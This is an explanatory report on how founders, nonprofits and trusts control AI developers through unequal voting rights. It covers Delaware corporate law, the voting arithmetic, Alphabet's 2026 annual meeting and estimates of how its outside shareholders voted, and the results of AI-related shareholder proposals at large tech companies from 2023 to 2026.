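# Minority shareholders and control of AI companies with unequal voting rights

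## How shares, votes and control come apart

The people who control the biggest AI developers mostly own a much smaller share of the company than of its votes. Founders at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX hold shares that carry extra votes. A nonprofit controls OpenAI. At Anthropic, a trust elects a majority of the directors, and the founders have a voting share of their own. Anyone else who holds stock in one of these companies is a minority shareholder, even where these shareholders together own most of the company.

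An ordinary share carries both a claim on the company's money and a vote. A holder's economic interest is the fraction of the company's profits and value that their shares bring them, and their voting power is the fraction of all votes they can cast. The two are equal in a company with one kind of share. They differ when the charter (the founding document a company files with its state) sets different terms for different shares, and American law gives founders wide freedom to do this. Delaware's law matters most because so many large companies incorporate there, though Tesla and SpaceX reincorporated in Texas in 2024.

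### Who decides what

Shareholders own the company in a loose sense, but the board of directors alone has authority over the business. Every state has its own version of this rule, according to Open Casebook. Delaware's is section 141, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*. Shareholders elect the directors, normally once a year. The directors hire the chief executive and oversee the other managers, and they can fire them. The board is also formally responsible for long-term strategy, according to the State of Delaware's official guide, *The Delaware Way*, though in practice managers develop it and the board approves it. So a shareholder who objects to a military contract, or to the release of a risky model, usually has no vote on it but can vote for different directors.

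The default rules for electing directors heavily favor the largest block of votes. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share has one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and the candidates with the most votes win. Holders of 51% of the votes can therefore fill every board seat. A charter can soften this by allowing cumulative voting, which lets a small holder cast all their votes for one candidate. If nobody runs against the company's candidates, a single vote in favor is enough to elect them, unless the company has adopted a stricter rule. A majority can usually also remove directors, with or without a reason.

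Shareholders also vote on a few other matters, such as mergers, a sale of substantially all the assets, and changes to the charter. Charter changes matter most for unequal voting because the charter creates it. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital*, the board must first adopt a resolution proposing the change, and then holders of a majority of the outstanding votes must approve it, so outside shareholders can't start the process. A founder with most of the votes can therefore block an end to unequal voting either through the board or at the shareholder meeting. Shareholders can put their own resolutions on the ballot, but these are normally only advisory.

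### Ways to separate votes from ownership

Companies most often separate voting power from share ownership by issuing more than one class of stock. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends* allows a class to have full, limited or no voting powers. In a typical dual-class company, the public buys Class A shares with one vote each and the founders keep Class B shares with ten, while both classes earn the same money per share. Some companies add another class with no votes. A record 41% of the companies that went public in 2025 had dual-class stock, according to data compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter and reported in *Senate takes aim, gently, at tech companies' supervoting stock* (Hoffman, 2026). Stock exchanges do little to prevent these structures, and the New York Stock Exchange dropped its one-share-one-vote policy in the 1980s.

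Extra votes can depend on who holds a share. At the dating-app company Bumble, a share had ten votes if the founder or the investment firm Blackstone held it, and one vote if anyone else did. This gave the pair 92.2% of the votes. A shareholder sued, and Vice Chancellor Laster (2023) upheld the arrangement in *Colon v. Bumble, Inc*. Bumble's charter did include a sunset clause, a rule that ends unequal voting after a set time or event. Bumble's would take effect seven years after the listing, or if the pair's stake fell below 7.5%.

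A company can also create a special share whose main use is to elect directors. Its charter may give any class of stock the right to fill one or more board seats, and may give those directors more than one vote each. The class can consist of a single share worth almost nothing, and only the holder of that share can remove those directors without cause. Someone who adds up votes across the whole company will miss the holder's power, because ordinary shareholders don't vote on those seats.

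Votes can also go to a body that has no owners, such as a nonprofit or a trust. A nonprofit corporation usually has no shares. Its board often picks its own successors, and in Delaware a majority of the board can by default rewrite the nonprofit's charter without anyone else's approval. In a trust, the trustees cast the votes under the terms of the trust agreement. Nobody can take over a nonprofit or a trust by offering its shareholders a high price, and the people in charge need not have any money at stake. This lack of a financial stake is often the reason for choosing such a body, since trustees who gain nothing from a higher share price may be more willing to accept a lower one.

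### The arithmetic

Suppose a fraction s of all the shares carries k votes each, and the rest, 1 − s, carries one vote each. Counting in units of the total number of shares, the high-vote holders have ks votes and everyone else has 1 − s. The voting power of the high-vote holders is

ks / (ks + 1 − s)

They have a majority when ks is larger than 1 − s, which rearranges to

s > 1 / (k + 1)

If high-vote shares carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one, the high-vote holders have a majority of the votes when they own more than one eleventh, or 9.1%, of all shares (Laster rounds it to 10%). To get more than a fraction q of the votes, they need more than q / (q + k(1 − q)) of all shares, where k is the number of votes per high-vote share.

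| Votes per high-vote share | Stake needed for a third of the votes | Stake needed for half | Stake needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 4.8% | 9.1% |

The thresholds include one-third because it appears in Delaware's definition of a controlling shareholder. Some charters also require a two-thirds vote for certain changes, so holders of more than a third of the votes can block them.

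Non-voting shares further reduce the stake founders need for a majority of votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares, where the founders own 10 with ten votes each and the public owns 90 with one vote each. The founders have 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%. If the company raises money by selling 100 more one-vote shares, the founders drop to 100 of 290 votes, or 34.5%, and lose their majority. If it sells 100 non-voting shares instead, they own 5% of the company and keep 52.6% of the votes. They would keep the same share of the votes even if the company sold 900 non-voting shares and their stake fell to 1%. In general, if the founders' shares carry k votes each and a fraction n of all shares carries none, the stake needed for a majority falls from 1 / (k + 1) to (1 − n) / (k + 1).

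These formulas assume that all holders of high-vote shares vote together. A founder who owns a fraction a of the company in high-vote shares and b in ordinary shares has (ka + b) / (ks + 1 − s) of the votes. Two founders can therefore easily have a majority together even if neither has one alone.

Federal rules require a company to publish only the total votes on each proposal, as the Office of Representative Casten (2026) explained when promoting a bill to require results by class. Readers can estimate outside shareholders' support by subtracting the insiders' votes. If insiders with 52.6% of the votes all oppose a proposal and it still gets 30%, then 30 of the outsiders' 47.4 percentage points went in favor, or 63% of their votes. This estimate assumes that everybody voted and that the insiders voted together.

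### What a minority shareholder keeps

A company's charter can remove all voting rights from a class of shares but, according to Laster, not the holders' rights to inspect the company's records or sue over disloyalty.

Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders fiduciary duties, meaning that they must use their power for others' benefit, not their own. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first. Courts enforce the duty of loyalty much more strictly. Under the business judgment rule, judges leave a decision alone, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and acted carefully and in good faith. A breach of the duty of care generally takes gross negligence, and a charter can free directors from paying damages even for that. So a minority shareholder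 who thinks the founder is spending too much on data centers has almost no case, while one who thinks the founder sold the company a private startup at far too high a price may have a good case.

A controlling shareholder also owes a duty of loyalty. Delaware's statute, as amended in March 2025, defines the term to include anyone with a majority of the votes for directors or the right to choose a majority of the board. It also includes anyone with at least a third of the votes whose managerial authority gives them power equivalent to that of a majority holder. A holder of ten-vote shares can reach a third of the votes with about 4.8% of the equity if all other shares carry one vote.

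The same amendment made deals between a company and its controller easier to defend. Shareholders can't win damages or a court order for breach of fiduciary duty if the deal was fair, if an informed committee of at least two disinterested directors approved it in good faith and without gross negligence, or if it required a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders and got it. A buyout that takes the company private needs both the committee's approval and the shareholder vote, unless the deal was fair. The State of Delaware's guide still describes the older position, in which major deals with a controller faced a court's fairness review whatever procedure the board had followed. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendment, including its retroactive effect, on February 27, 2026 (Perla, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments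 to Delaware General Corporation Law*).

Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to get approval from such a committee, from the disinterested shareholders, or from both. The committee deserves some suspicion because the controller elects its members, but under the statute that alone does not make them interested. At a listed company, a director whom the board finds independent by the exchange's criteria is also presumed disinterested, and a plaintiff can rebut that presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts."

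Many claims of this kind belong to the company, because the company overpaid. Directors rarely sue themselves or the person who put them on the board, so a shareholder may bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit in the company's name. Any damages go to the company. The shareholder must usually first ask the board to sue, or show that the board is too compromised to decide. Shareholders sue for themselves when the harm falls on them directly, such as when a company denies them a vote they are due.

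A shareholder who needs facts for a lawsuit can demand the company's books and records, if they have a proper purpose and describe what they want precisely enough. They can get board minutes, the papers that directors saw, and some other formal documents, but usually not emails. A court can order records beyond the statutory list only in narrow cases. In most of these, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential.

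If a charter amendment would harm the powers or special rights of one class of stock, holders of that class vote on it separately, even if their shares normally have no vote. They can use this class vote to block some harmful changes, but not to get better terms.

A minority shareholder can sell, but the buyer gets the same weak vote, so the sale doesn't directly change who controls the company. If many shareholders sell, the share price can fall, which hurts a company that pays its staff in stock or needs to raise money. In a private company, contracts often restrict selling.

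### Exchange rules, public benefit corporations and charities

Stock exchanges ordinarily require most of a listed company's directors to be independent. FindLaw's *SEC Approves NYSE and NASDAQ Proposals Relating to Director Independence* covers the main exception, the "controlled company," in which one person, group or company holds more than 50% of the voting power. Its board may have more insiders than independent directors, and it doesn't need independent committees for pay and nominations, though it still needs an independent audit committee. Because the test is based on voting power rather than the amount invested, founders who act as a group can meet it with a tenth of the shares.

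A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware has allowed the form since 2013 (Greecher, Griffin-Stanco and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). Directors of an ordinary corporation must seek value for shareholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit in the charter and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This duty is hard to enforce. The directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, so the public can't sue. Shareholders can sue over the balance only if together they own at least 2% of the stock or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. An informed and disinterested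 decision satisfies a director's duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. The company must report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require that.

Delaware's first ruling on these duties, on July 29, 2026, gave directors broad discretion. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) considered the sale of control of MPower, a student lender that urgently needed cash. Two funds that already owned about a quarter of the stock offered $20 million on terms that would raise their stake to nearly 85%. According to the complaint, holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board asking for a vote. They didn't get one, and a committee of three independent directors approved the deal. Directors who sell control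 of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that this duty doesn't bind directors of a public benefit corporation, who have other interests to weigh, and dismissed the suit. The dismissal was partly due to weak pleading, since the shareholders had complained only about the search for a better deal and had never asked for the company's records. Cook left open whether courts should review a sale of control more closely than an everyday business decision.

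A charity has no shareholders whose interests its directors must weigh. The directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, its assets must stay devoted to that purpose, and nobody may take out profits as an owner would. With no owners to enforce these rules, that job falls mainly to the state attorney general, who can investigate, go to court, and object if the charity sells its assets for too little. Donors, staff and the public usually can't sue. A charity may control a for-profit company, but its directors must use that control for the charity's purpose. Delaware forbids a nonprofit nonstock corporation to merge with a public benefit corporation, so a charity that wants a public benefit corporation to carry on its business has to hold shares or other rights in it.

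### Control and influence

Holders of more than half of MPower's stock lost a dispute over the company's future because the law gave that decision to the board. Formal control is the power to make a decision under the rules, whether by winning the vote, appointing the directors or amending the charter. It is fairly easy to establish from the charter and the share counts. Influence over a particular decision is harder to establish because it can also come from leverage, the ability to change a company's decision without holding the votes to make it. Employees can threaten to quit, a cloud supplier can withhold computing power, and an attorney general can refuse consent, so a founder who has every vote needed may still give way.

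It is hard to prove that pressure from outside shareholders changed a controller's decision. A company that drops a plan after shareholders complain might have dropped it anyway, and executives like to say that they listened. Testing for influence in any dispute means comparing what the controller first wanted with what happened, then looking for evidence besides timing that ties the change to the shareholders' pressure. It also matters whether the controller can undo the result later. Outside shareholders gain more from a concession written into the charter and protected by a class vote than from a promise by the chief executive.

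## Alphabet: the founders' majority at the 2026 annual meeting

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, gave up their posts as chief executive and president of its parent company, Alphabet, in December 2019, but kept a majority of the votes. On April 6, 2026, the date that determined who could vote at that year's annual meeting, Page held 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Together they can elect the whole board. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, holds less than 1% of the votes.

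### Three classes of stock

The public can buy Alphabet's Class A and Class C shares on the stock exchange. Class B shares aren't listed, and insiders hold nearly all of them.

| Class | Votes per share | Shares (millions) | Share of all stock | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5,824 | 48.1% | 41.1% |
| B | 10 | 836 | 6.9% | 58.9% |
| C | 0 | 5,456 | 45.0% | 0% |

The Class C count comes from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. The founders' Class B shares make up 6.2% of all stock. The founders may have a larger economic interest, since the proxy statement's ownership table excludes Class C shares.

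Google had only Class A and Class B shares when it went public in 2004. Whenever it issued Class A shares to pay staff or buy another company, the founders' percentage of the votes fell slightly. In April 2012 it announced a non-voting class, Class C, that would prevent this dilution. Shareholders would get one Class C share for each share they already held, so the distribution itself would not change anyone's voting power. Shareholders approved the plan that June. Investors who now campaign for equal voting say that outside shareholders opposed it and that it passed because of the insiders' ten-vote shares.

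Some shareholders sued in Delaware, arguing that the directors had breached their duties by helping the founders keep control at everyone else's expense. The two sides settled in June 2013, shortly before the trial. Google agreed to compensate holders of the nonvoting Class C shares if those shares traded on average at least 1% below Class A during their first year, with larger payments for larger gaps. It issued the Class C shares in April 2014 and paid about $522 million in 2015.

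Alphabet now pays all its staff stock awards in non-voting Class C shares. Stock-based pay cost the company $24.95 billion in 2025, and at the 2026 meeting shareholders added 200 million Class C shares to the staff plan, leaving about 1.02 billion available to issue. If Alphabet issued all of those as Class A shares instead, with nothing else changed, the founders' share of the votes would fall from 52.7% to 49.2%. If every existing Class C share had one vote, the founders would have about 38%, plus the votes of any Class C shares they own.

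Selling new shares barely affects their control either. On June 1, 2026, four days before the meeting, Alphabet (2026) announced a proposal to raise $80 billion in equity for AI infrastructure. In the prospectus for a sale of Class A and Class C shares that year, Alphabet said Class B shares would carry 58.83% of the votes after the offering, down from 58.93% in April.

The founders could lose their majority by selling their own stock, because a Class B share turns into a Class A share when its holder sells it. Based on the April figures, they could sell about 70 million of their 748 million Class B shares before their combined share of the votes fell to half.

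### The proposal for equal voting

Shareholders voted on fourteen items on June 5, 2026, counting the election of ten directors as one. Everything the board supported passed, and all ten shareholder proposals, which the board opposed, failed.

NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan and Mercy Investment Services submitted the best supported of the ten proposals. They asked the board to take all practicable steps toward one vote for every share, including Class C, and suggested phasing out the current structure over seven years. They argued that Alphabet takes the public's money but refuses shareholders an equal voice, and that workers paid in Class C shares have no say over the executives. The board answered that the structure shields the company from short-term pressure and lets managers take large risks, such as its early work on AI. It also pointed to its independent chair and committees,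 although the founders have enough votes to elect those directors too.

Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) gives the result as 3,847 million votes for, 8,503 million against and 20 million abstentions. Abstentions count toward the total, so support was 31.1%.

### Estimating how outside shareholders voted

Alphabet doesn't publish results by class. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* therefore assumes that every Class B holder voted and followed the board's advice. The calculation goes like this:

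1. Class B has 835.8 million shares with ten votes each, or 8,358 million votes.
2. Holders of both classes cast 12,370 million votes on the proposal. Without Class B, 4,013 million remain, all from Class A.
3. Without Class B, the votes against fall from 8,503 million to 145 million.
4. The 3,847 million votes in favor are 95.9% of 4,013 million.

This method produces the highest Class A support that the published totals allow, although the analysis calls it conservative. If some Class B holders voted for the proposal, fewer of the 3,847 million votes in favor came from Class A. If some didn't vote, more of the votes against came from Class A. Either way, support among Class A holders was lower than 95.9%.

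The estimate of Class A support for equal voting is lower if some Class B holders also voted for it. Alphabet's directors and executive officers hold 92.2% of Class B, and the holders of the other 7.8% have 654 million votes. If all of those holders voted for the proposal, 3,193 million of the votes in favor came from Class A, and Class A support was 79.6%. If the directors and executive officers other than Page and Brin also voted their Class B shares for it, Class A support was still 74%.

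Most Class A votes cast were therefore almost certainly in favor. For that to be wrong, holders of about 22% of Class B would have to have supported the proposal. Everyone except the founders holds only 10.5%, so at least one founder would have to have voted to give up his own power. Nearly a third of Class A votes didn't count toward the result, mostly because the holders stayed away or gave their brokers no instructions. Even if all of those had been cast against the proposal, support would still have been between 55% and 66%.

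Another method avoids guessing about the 7.8% by removing only the insiders' votes and keeping all others, regardless of class. The insiders' Class B shares carry 7,703 million votes. Without them, 4,667 million votes remain, of which 82.4% were for equal voting. This is the closest match to an unaffiliated vote, and it assumes only that the insiders voted with the board.

The choice of method matters much more for executive pay, on which Alphabet holds an advisory vote every three years. Official support was 80.8%. According to the analysis, support was 40.7% without Class B, and a majority of outside voting power opposed the pay program.

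| Who is counted | Support for equal voting | Support for executive pay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (official result) | 31.1% | 80.8% |
| Class A, if all of Class B followed the board | 95.9% | 40.7% |
| Class A, if the 7.8% of Class B outside insiders' hands opposed the board | 79.6% | 57.0% |
| Everyone except insiders | 82.4% | 49.0% |

When only the insiders' votes are excluded, 49% of the votes were for the pay program, 50% were against and 1% were abstentions. Outside shareholders were therefore about evenly split, and it is uncertain whether most of them opposed the program. They won't get another vote on it until 2029.

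Directors did better. John Hennessy, the independent chair, had the weakest result, with 85% in the official count and an estimated 53.8% without Class B, the lowest figure the vote totals allow. Outside shareholders alone would therefore have re-elected the entire board.

These estimates are poor evidence of small investors' views, because large asset managers vote on behalf of millions of clients. BlackRock alone held 6.1% of Class A at its last disclosure. The estimates also exclude the owners of Class C, who hold 45% of the stock and had no vote. And investors risk nothing by supporting equal voting when everyone knows that the proposal will fail and that the board could ignore it even if it passed. Some of them might hesitate if their votes could end the founders' control.

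### The AI proposals

Four of the ten shareholder proposals were explicitly about AI. The last column below is calculated with all Class B votes removed, so it shows the most support each could have had among Class A votes.

| Proposal | Lead sponsor | Official support | Highest possible Class A support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on water use and AI | Inspire Investing | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Board oversight of AI | SHARE, for a church pension plan | 3.7% | 11.5% |
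| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on the use of data in AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.2% | 37.6% |

Most Class A votes went against each of the four proposals, so the founders' votes didn't decide any of them. Only the last two got more support than a proposal on climate goals, which got 7.3%, although the analysis says all four did.

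Inspire Investing asked how Alphabet's water policies serve long-term shareholder value as the company expands its AI data centers. The board replied that Alphabet already publishes water figures by data center location and that a separate report would duplicate them.

Vancity wanted an outside assessment of what more Alphabet could do about false information from its AI products. It cited lawsuits over such falsehoods and a finding by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of information, that Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time. The board acknowledged that language models sometimes get things wrong. It described its existing safeguards, including SynthID, which puts hidden watermarks in AI-generated content, and more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which an internal team tried to make the models fail.

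The National Legal and Policy Center asked for a yearly report on the risks of using personal, copyrighted or otherwise improperly obtained data to train AI. The board said Alphabet keeps detailed records of where its AI data comes from and lets web publishers opt out of having their sites used for training. These records are internal, so the board's answer didn't give shareholders the risk assessment the sponsor wanted.

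The Shareholder Association for Research & Education (SHARE) filed the proposal on board oversight for the United Church of Canada's pension plan. SHARE wanted the Audit Committee's charter to cover AI and its risks to human rights. In October 2025 the board had removed civil and human rights from the committee's listed duties. *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (2023), from the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, shows that the previous charter included them. The board replied that all its directors oversee AI strategy and that broadly worded charters let committees adapt to new risks. It added that a new Risk and Compliance Committee, created in October 2025, handles legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, "including those related to AI, as needed."

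### Where the new committee came from

The Risk and Compliance Committee resulted from a lawsuit. In December 2021 two public pension funds, one for Detroit's police and firefighters and one for employees of Bucks County, filed derivative suits in federal court in California after using their inspection rights to get board papers. They accused Alphabet's directors and officers of breaching their duties over the business practices behind the antitrust cases against Google, and also sued Page and Brin as controlling shareholders. The defendants denied any wrongdoing. The court paused the litigation while the antitrust cases went ahead, and the two sides negotiated through a mediator.

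Alphabet's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025), filed on May 30, required the board to move oversight of certain regulatory and compliance matters from its Audit and Compliance Committee to a new Risk and Compliance Committee. It also required Alphabet to spend at least $500 million on compliance within ten years.

The evidence that the suit caused the change is strong. At a hearing on July 8, 2025, Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, called the committee "a hundred percent this lawsuit" and said he didn't believe the company would otherwise have agreed to it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025). The plaintiffs' lawyer, Patrick Coughlin, said the two sides had argued about it for a year and a half and that his clients wouldn't have settled without it. Both men had a reason to credit the suit, because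 Feldman wanted the judge to approve the deal and Coughlin wanted her to approve his fees. But the timing supports them. The judge gave final approval on September 30, according to Eslinger's *Alphabet Judge OKs $500M Investor Deal But Slashes Fee Ask* (2025), and the board set up the committee in October.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests instead that SHARE's proposal led the company to act before the vote. That can't be right, because SHARE complains in the proposal about the charter changes of October 2025 and so must have written it after them. Investors had also asked for a board committee on risk in the 2023 resolution, more than two years before Alphabet created one.

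The rest of the settlement is harder to credit to the plaintiffs. Judge Rita Lin thought that government investigations had probably caused most of the internal reforms, which had begun around 2021 and 2022. She had also pointed out, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), that the $500 million was a total and not an addition to existing spending. Over ten years, that is $50 million a year, less than the $78 million Alphabet spent on a single compliance project in 2024. Feldman expected the company to spend the money much faster, and said it had nearly used up a similar ten-year, $310 million commitment from an earlier derivative settlement in five years. Lin concluded that the committee was the main gain and awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $37 million of the $80 million they had sought.

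So two pension funds got a change in the board's structure that they didn't have the votes to force. The board then presented the change as its own improvement. In his letter to shareholders before the 2026 meeting, Hennessy attributed the committee to the board's "commitment to robust oversight," and the directors cited it when they opposed both the equal-voting proposal and SHARE's proposal on AI.

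Alphabet must keep the committee for at least four years from the settlement's final approval, and the court kept the power to enforce the governance terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025). It is less clear how much difference the committee makes in practice. The plaintiffs wanted it because they thought the Audit Committee was too busy with the accounts to deal with compliance. But the new committee's three members, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, also make up the Audit Committee, and they met only once as the new committee in 2025.

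## Shareholder resolutions on AI, 2023 to 2026

The AI proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot were part of a campaign that began at Microsoft in December 2023. Religious orders, a union pension fund, environmental groups, small investment firms and conservative activists have all taken part. None of their AI proposals has won a majority at Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet or Meta. Even a majority vote would be only advisory, so anything the campaign has achieved must have come from pressure on the companies.

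### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Before its annual meeting, a company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which lists the items to be voted on and lets them vote without attending. In 1942, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, introduced a rule that lets shareholders add their own resolutions to this document, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Shareholder Engagement in Flux* (2026). Under the current version, Rule 14a-8, a shareholder can put a resolution to all the other shareholders at the company's expense.

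A shareholder can file a proposal after holding as little as $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. Each shareholder may submit one proposal of up to 500 words per meeting.

A company that wants to leave out a proposal needs a ground that Rule 14a-8 recognizes, such as that the proposal interferes with ordinary business or that the company already does what the sponsor wants. It must notify the SEC and the sponsor at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement, according to Baker Botts' *SEC to defer to companies excluding most Rule 14a-8 shareholder proposals*. Until November 2025, companies usually also asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter. Such a letter confirmed that the staff wouldn't recommend enforcement action if the company omitted the proposal, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Announces Major Changes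 to Rule 14a-8* (2025).

SEC staff could also refuse a company's request to exclude a proposal, and one such refusal was among the AI campaign's first successes. Before Apple's 2024 meeting, the SEC ruled that the company couldn't keep a union fund's AI proposal from a vote (Goldman 2024, *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings*).

A company can also exclude a proposal if shareholders voted on much the same subject within the past three years and support in the latest vote was too low. The minimum is 5% if they have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15% if twice, and 25% if three times or more. High-vote shares count in full, so founders can keep a proposal off later ballots as well as defeat it. The proposal on AI data at Alphabet got about 12% in the official count in both 2025 and 2026, despite much higher support among outside shareholders,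 so the company can exclude a similar one for the next three years.

Sponsors often withdraw a proposal before the vote in exchange for a commitment that the company might not have made if the proposal had lost. The company also avoids a public count of the votes.

### Results at Microsoft, Apple and Amazon

No shareholder has a majority of the votes at Microsoft, Apple or Amazon, so their official voting results reflect investors' views much better than Alphabet's or Meta's.

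In 2023, the investment firm Arjuna Capital led a proposal asking Microsoft to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation and on its plans to reduce them. Krist Novoselic, the former bassist of Nirvana and a longtime shareholder, said at the meeting that Microsoft was releasing the technology without proper guardrails. The proposal received 1,075 million votes for and 4,004 million against, or 21.2% support (Microsoft, 2023).

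The pension trust of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, asked Apple to report on how it uses AI in its business and to disclose any ethical guidelines. The proposal got 37.5% of the vote in February 2024, according to Sustainable Investor's *Apple AI proposal galvanises investors*. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and the asset manager Legal & General had both promised to support it. They were Apple's eighth and tenth largest shareholders.

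A December 2024 proposal at Microsoft on the risks of training AI on improperly obtained data did almost as well. It got 36.2% support, according to *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability* in the resolutions database of PRI, an investor network. Arjuna's misinformation proposal returned at the same meeting and got 18.7%, according to PRI's *Report on AI Misinformation and Disinformation*.

| Company and date | Subject | Support |
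|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | AI misinformation | 21.2% |
| Apple, February 2024 | Use of AI and ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Sourcing of AI data | 36.2% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | AI misinformation | 18.7% |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Climate goals and AI data centers | 20.1% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Checks on customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | 26.3% |
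| Microsoft, December 2025 | Use of data in AI | 13.4% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | AI bias against religious or political views | 0.7% |
| Amazon, May 2026 | Climate goals and AI data centers | 18.4% |
| Amazon, May 2026 | An advisory council on AI and workers | 0.001% |

The December 2025 figures are from Microsoft (2025), and the Amazon figures are from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Apple's shareholders also rejected a proposal for a report on AI risks in February 2025, according to The Japan Times (2025).

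Average support for AI proposals across Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis, one of the two main firms that advise institutions on how to vote. The number of proposals grew over the same period, reaching double digits in 2026.

### Why support fell

Founders' votes explain most of the difference in support between companies. In 2026 the same shareholder proposal on climate goals and AI data centers got 18.4% of the vote at Amazon, 7.4% at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta. If the founders opposed it and all other shareholders voted, outside support was 15.7% at Alphabet and 17.6% at Meta, based on Glass Lewis's figures for the founders' voting power. Many outside shareholders don't vote, so the true figures are higher, at about 19% for Alphabet. Outside investors at the three companies therefore seem to have held similar views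 on the proposal.

But the founders had similar majorities in 2024, when average support was almost three times as high, so their votes can't explain the decline.

The mix of proposals accounts for some of the fall in average support from 2025 to 2026. Glass Lewis and Alphabet report nine of the 2026 results, and these nine average 7.7%. Without the two least popular proposals, for an advisory council at Amazon and a report on water at Alphabet, the average is 9.7%, almost exactly the 2025 figure. The 2025 group may also have included unpopular proposals, but results for repeated proposals also suggest that opinion barely moved between the two years. Support for the proposal on AI data went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet.

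Most of the decline came earlier, and Microsoft's two votes on AI data are the best evidence of what caused it. Support fell from 36.2% in December 2024 to 13.4% a year later, although the two proposals were very similar and the same conservative group, the National Legal and Policy Center, campaigned for both. The group urged a vote in favor of the first in *The case for voting FOR Proposal 9 on the 2024 Proxy Ballot* (2024) and presented the second itself, according to its *NLPC Again Presses Microsoft to Increase AI Risk Transparency* (2025). The sponsor's politics are therefore a poor explanation for the fall, unless investors came to care about them more.

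At the turnout Microsoft (2024) reported, the fall amounts to roughly 1.2 billion votes, or 16% of all the company's shares. Small investors are very unlikely to have moved that many votes, so large institutions must have changed their position, though the totals don't show which ones.

The obvious candidates are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. They run index funds, which hold every company in an index, so they can't sell the shares of a company they object to, and voting is one of their few ways to influence it. All three have pulled back from supporting environmental and social proposals, according to Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026), which also describes a political backlash against investing based on environmental and social concerns.

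A general decline in investor support can't fully explain the fall in votes for the AI data proposal at Microsoft, though. Support for a proposal about the company's data centers in countries with poor human rights records fell from 33.6% in 2023 to 27.5% in 2025, a much smaller drop over a longer period. At the 2025 meeting, a proposal on Microsoft's human rights checks got about twice as much support as the one on AI data. Investors seem to have turned against the AI data proposal in particular, perhaps because they or their advisers thought Microsoft had disclosed enough.

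Institutions own shares in thousands of companies and can't study every item put to a vote, so they buy research and recommendations from proxy advisers such as Glass Lewis and its larger rival, ISS. The Anti-Defamation League, which opposed the human rights proposal as anti-Israel, complained that a major proxy adviser and Norway's fund had supported it. Their support shows that the proposal had serious institutional backing, but not how many votes the adviser's recommendation added. *SEC Reshapes Shareholder Proposal Review* (Farkas, Rosner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the advisers are themselves under pressure from the Trump administration.

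Companies are also competing for small investors' votes. ExxonMobil has a program in which these investors can sign up to have their shares voted as management recommends at every meeting, IPE reports. They can't use it to vote against management.

Support also depends on a proposal's content. At Microsoft in 2025, the proposal on AI bias against religious or political views got 0.7% of the vote, and another on censorship got 0.8%. A 2023 proposal on ideology in the company's hiring policies, unrelated to AI, also got 0.8%. Investors reject this kind of proposal almost unanimously, but more than a third supported a conservative group's proposal on copyright and privacy risks.

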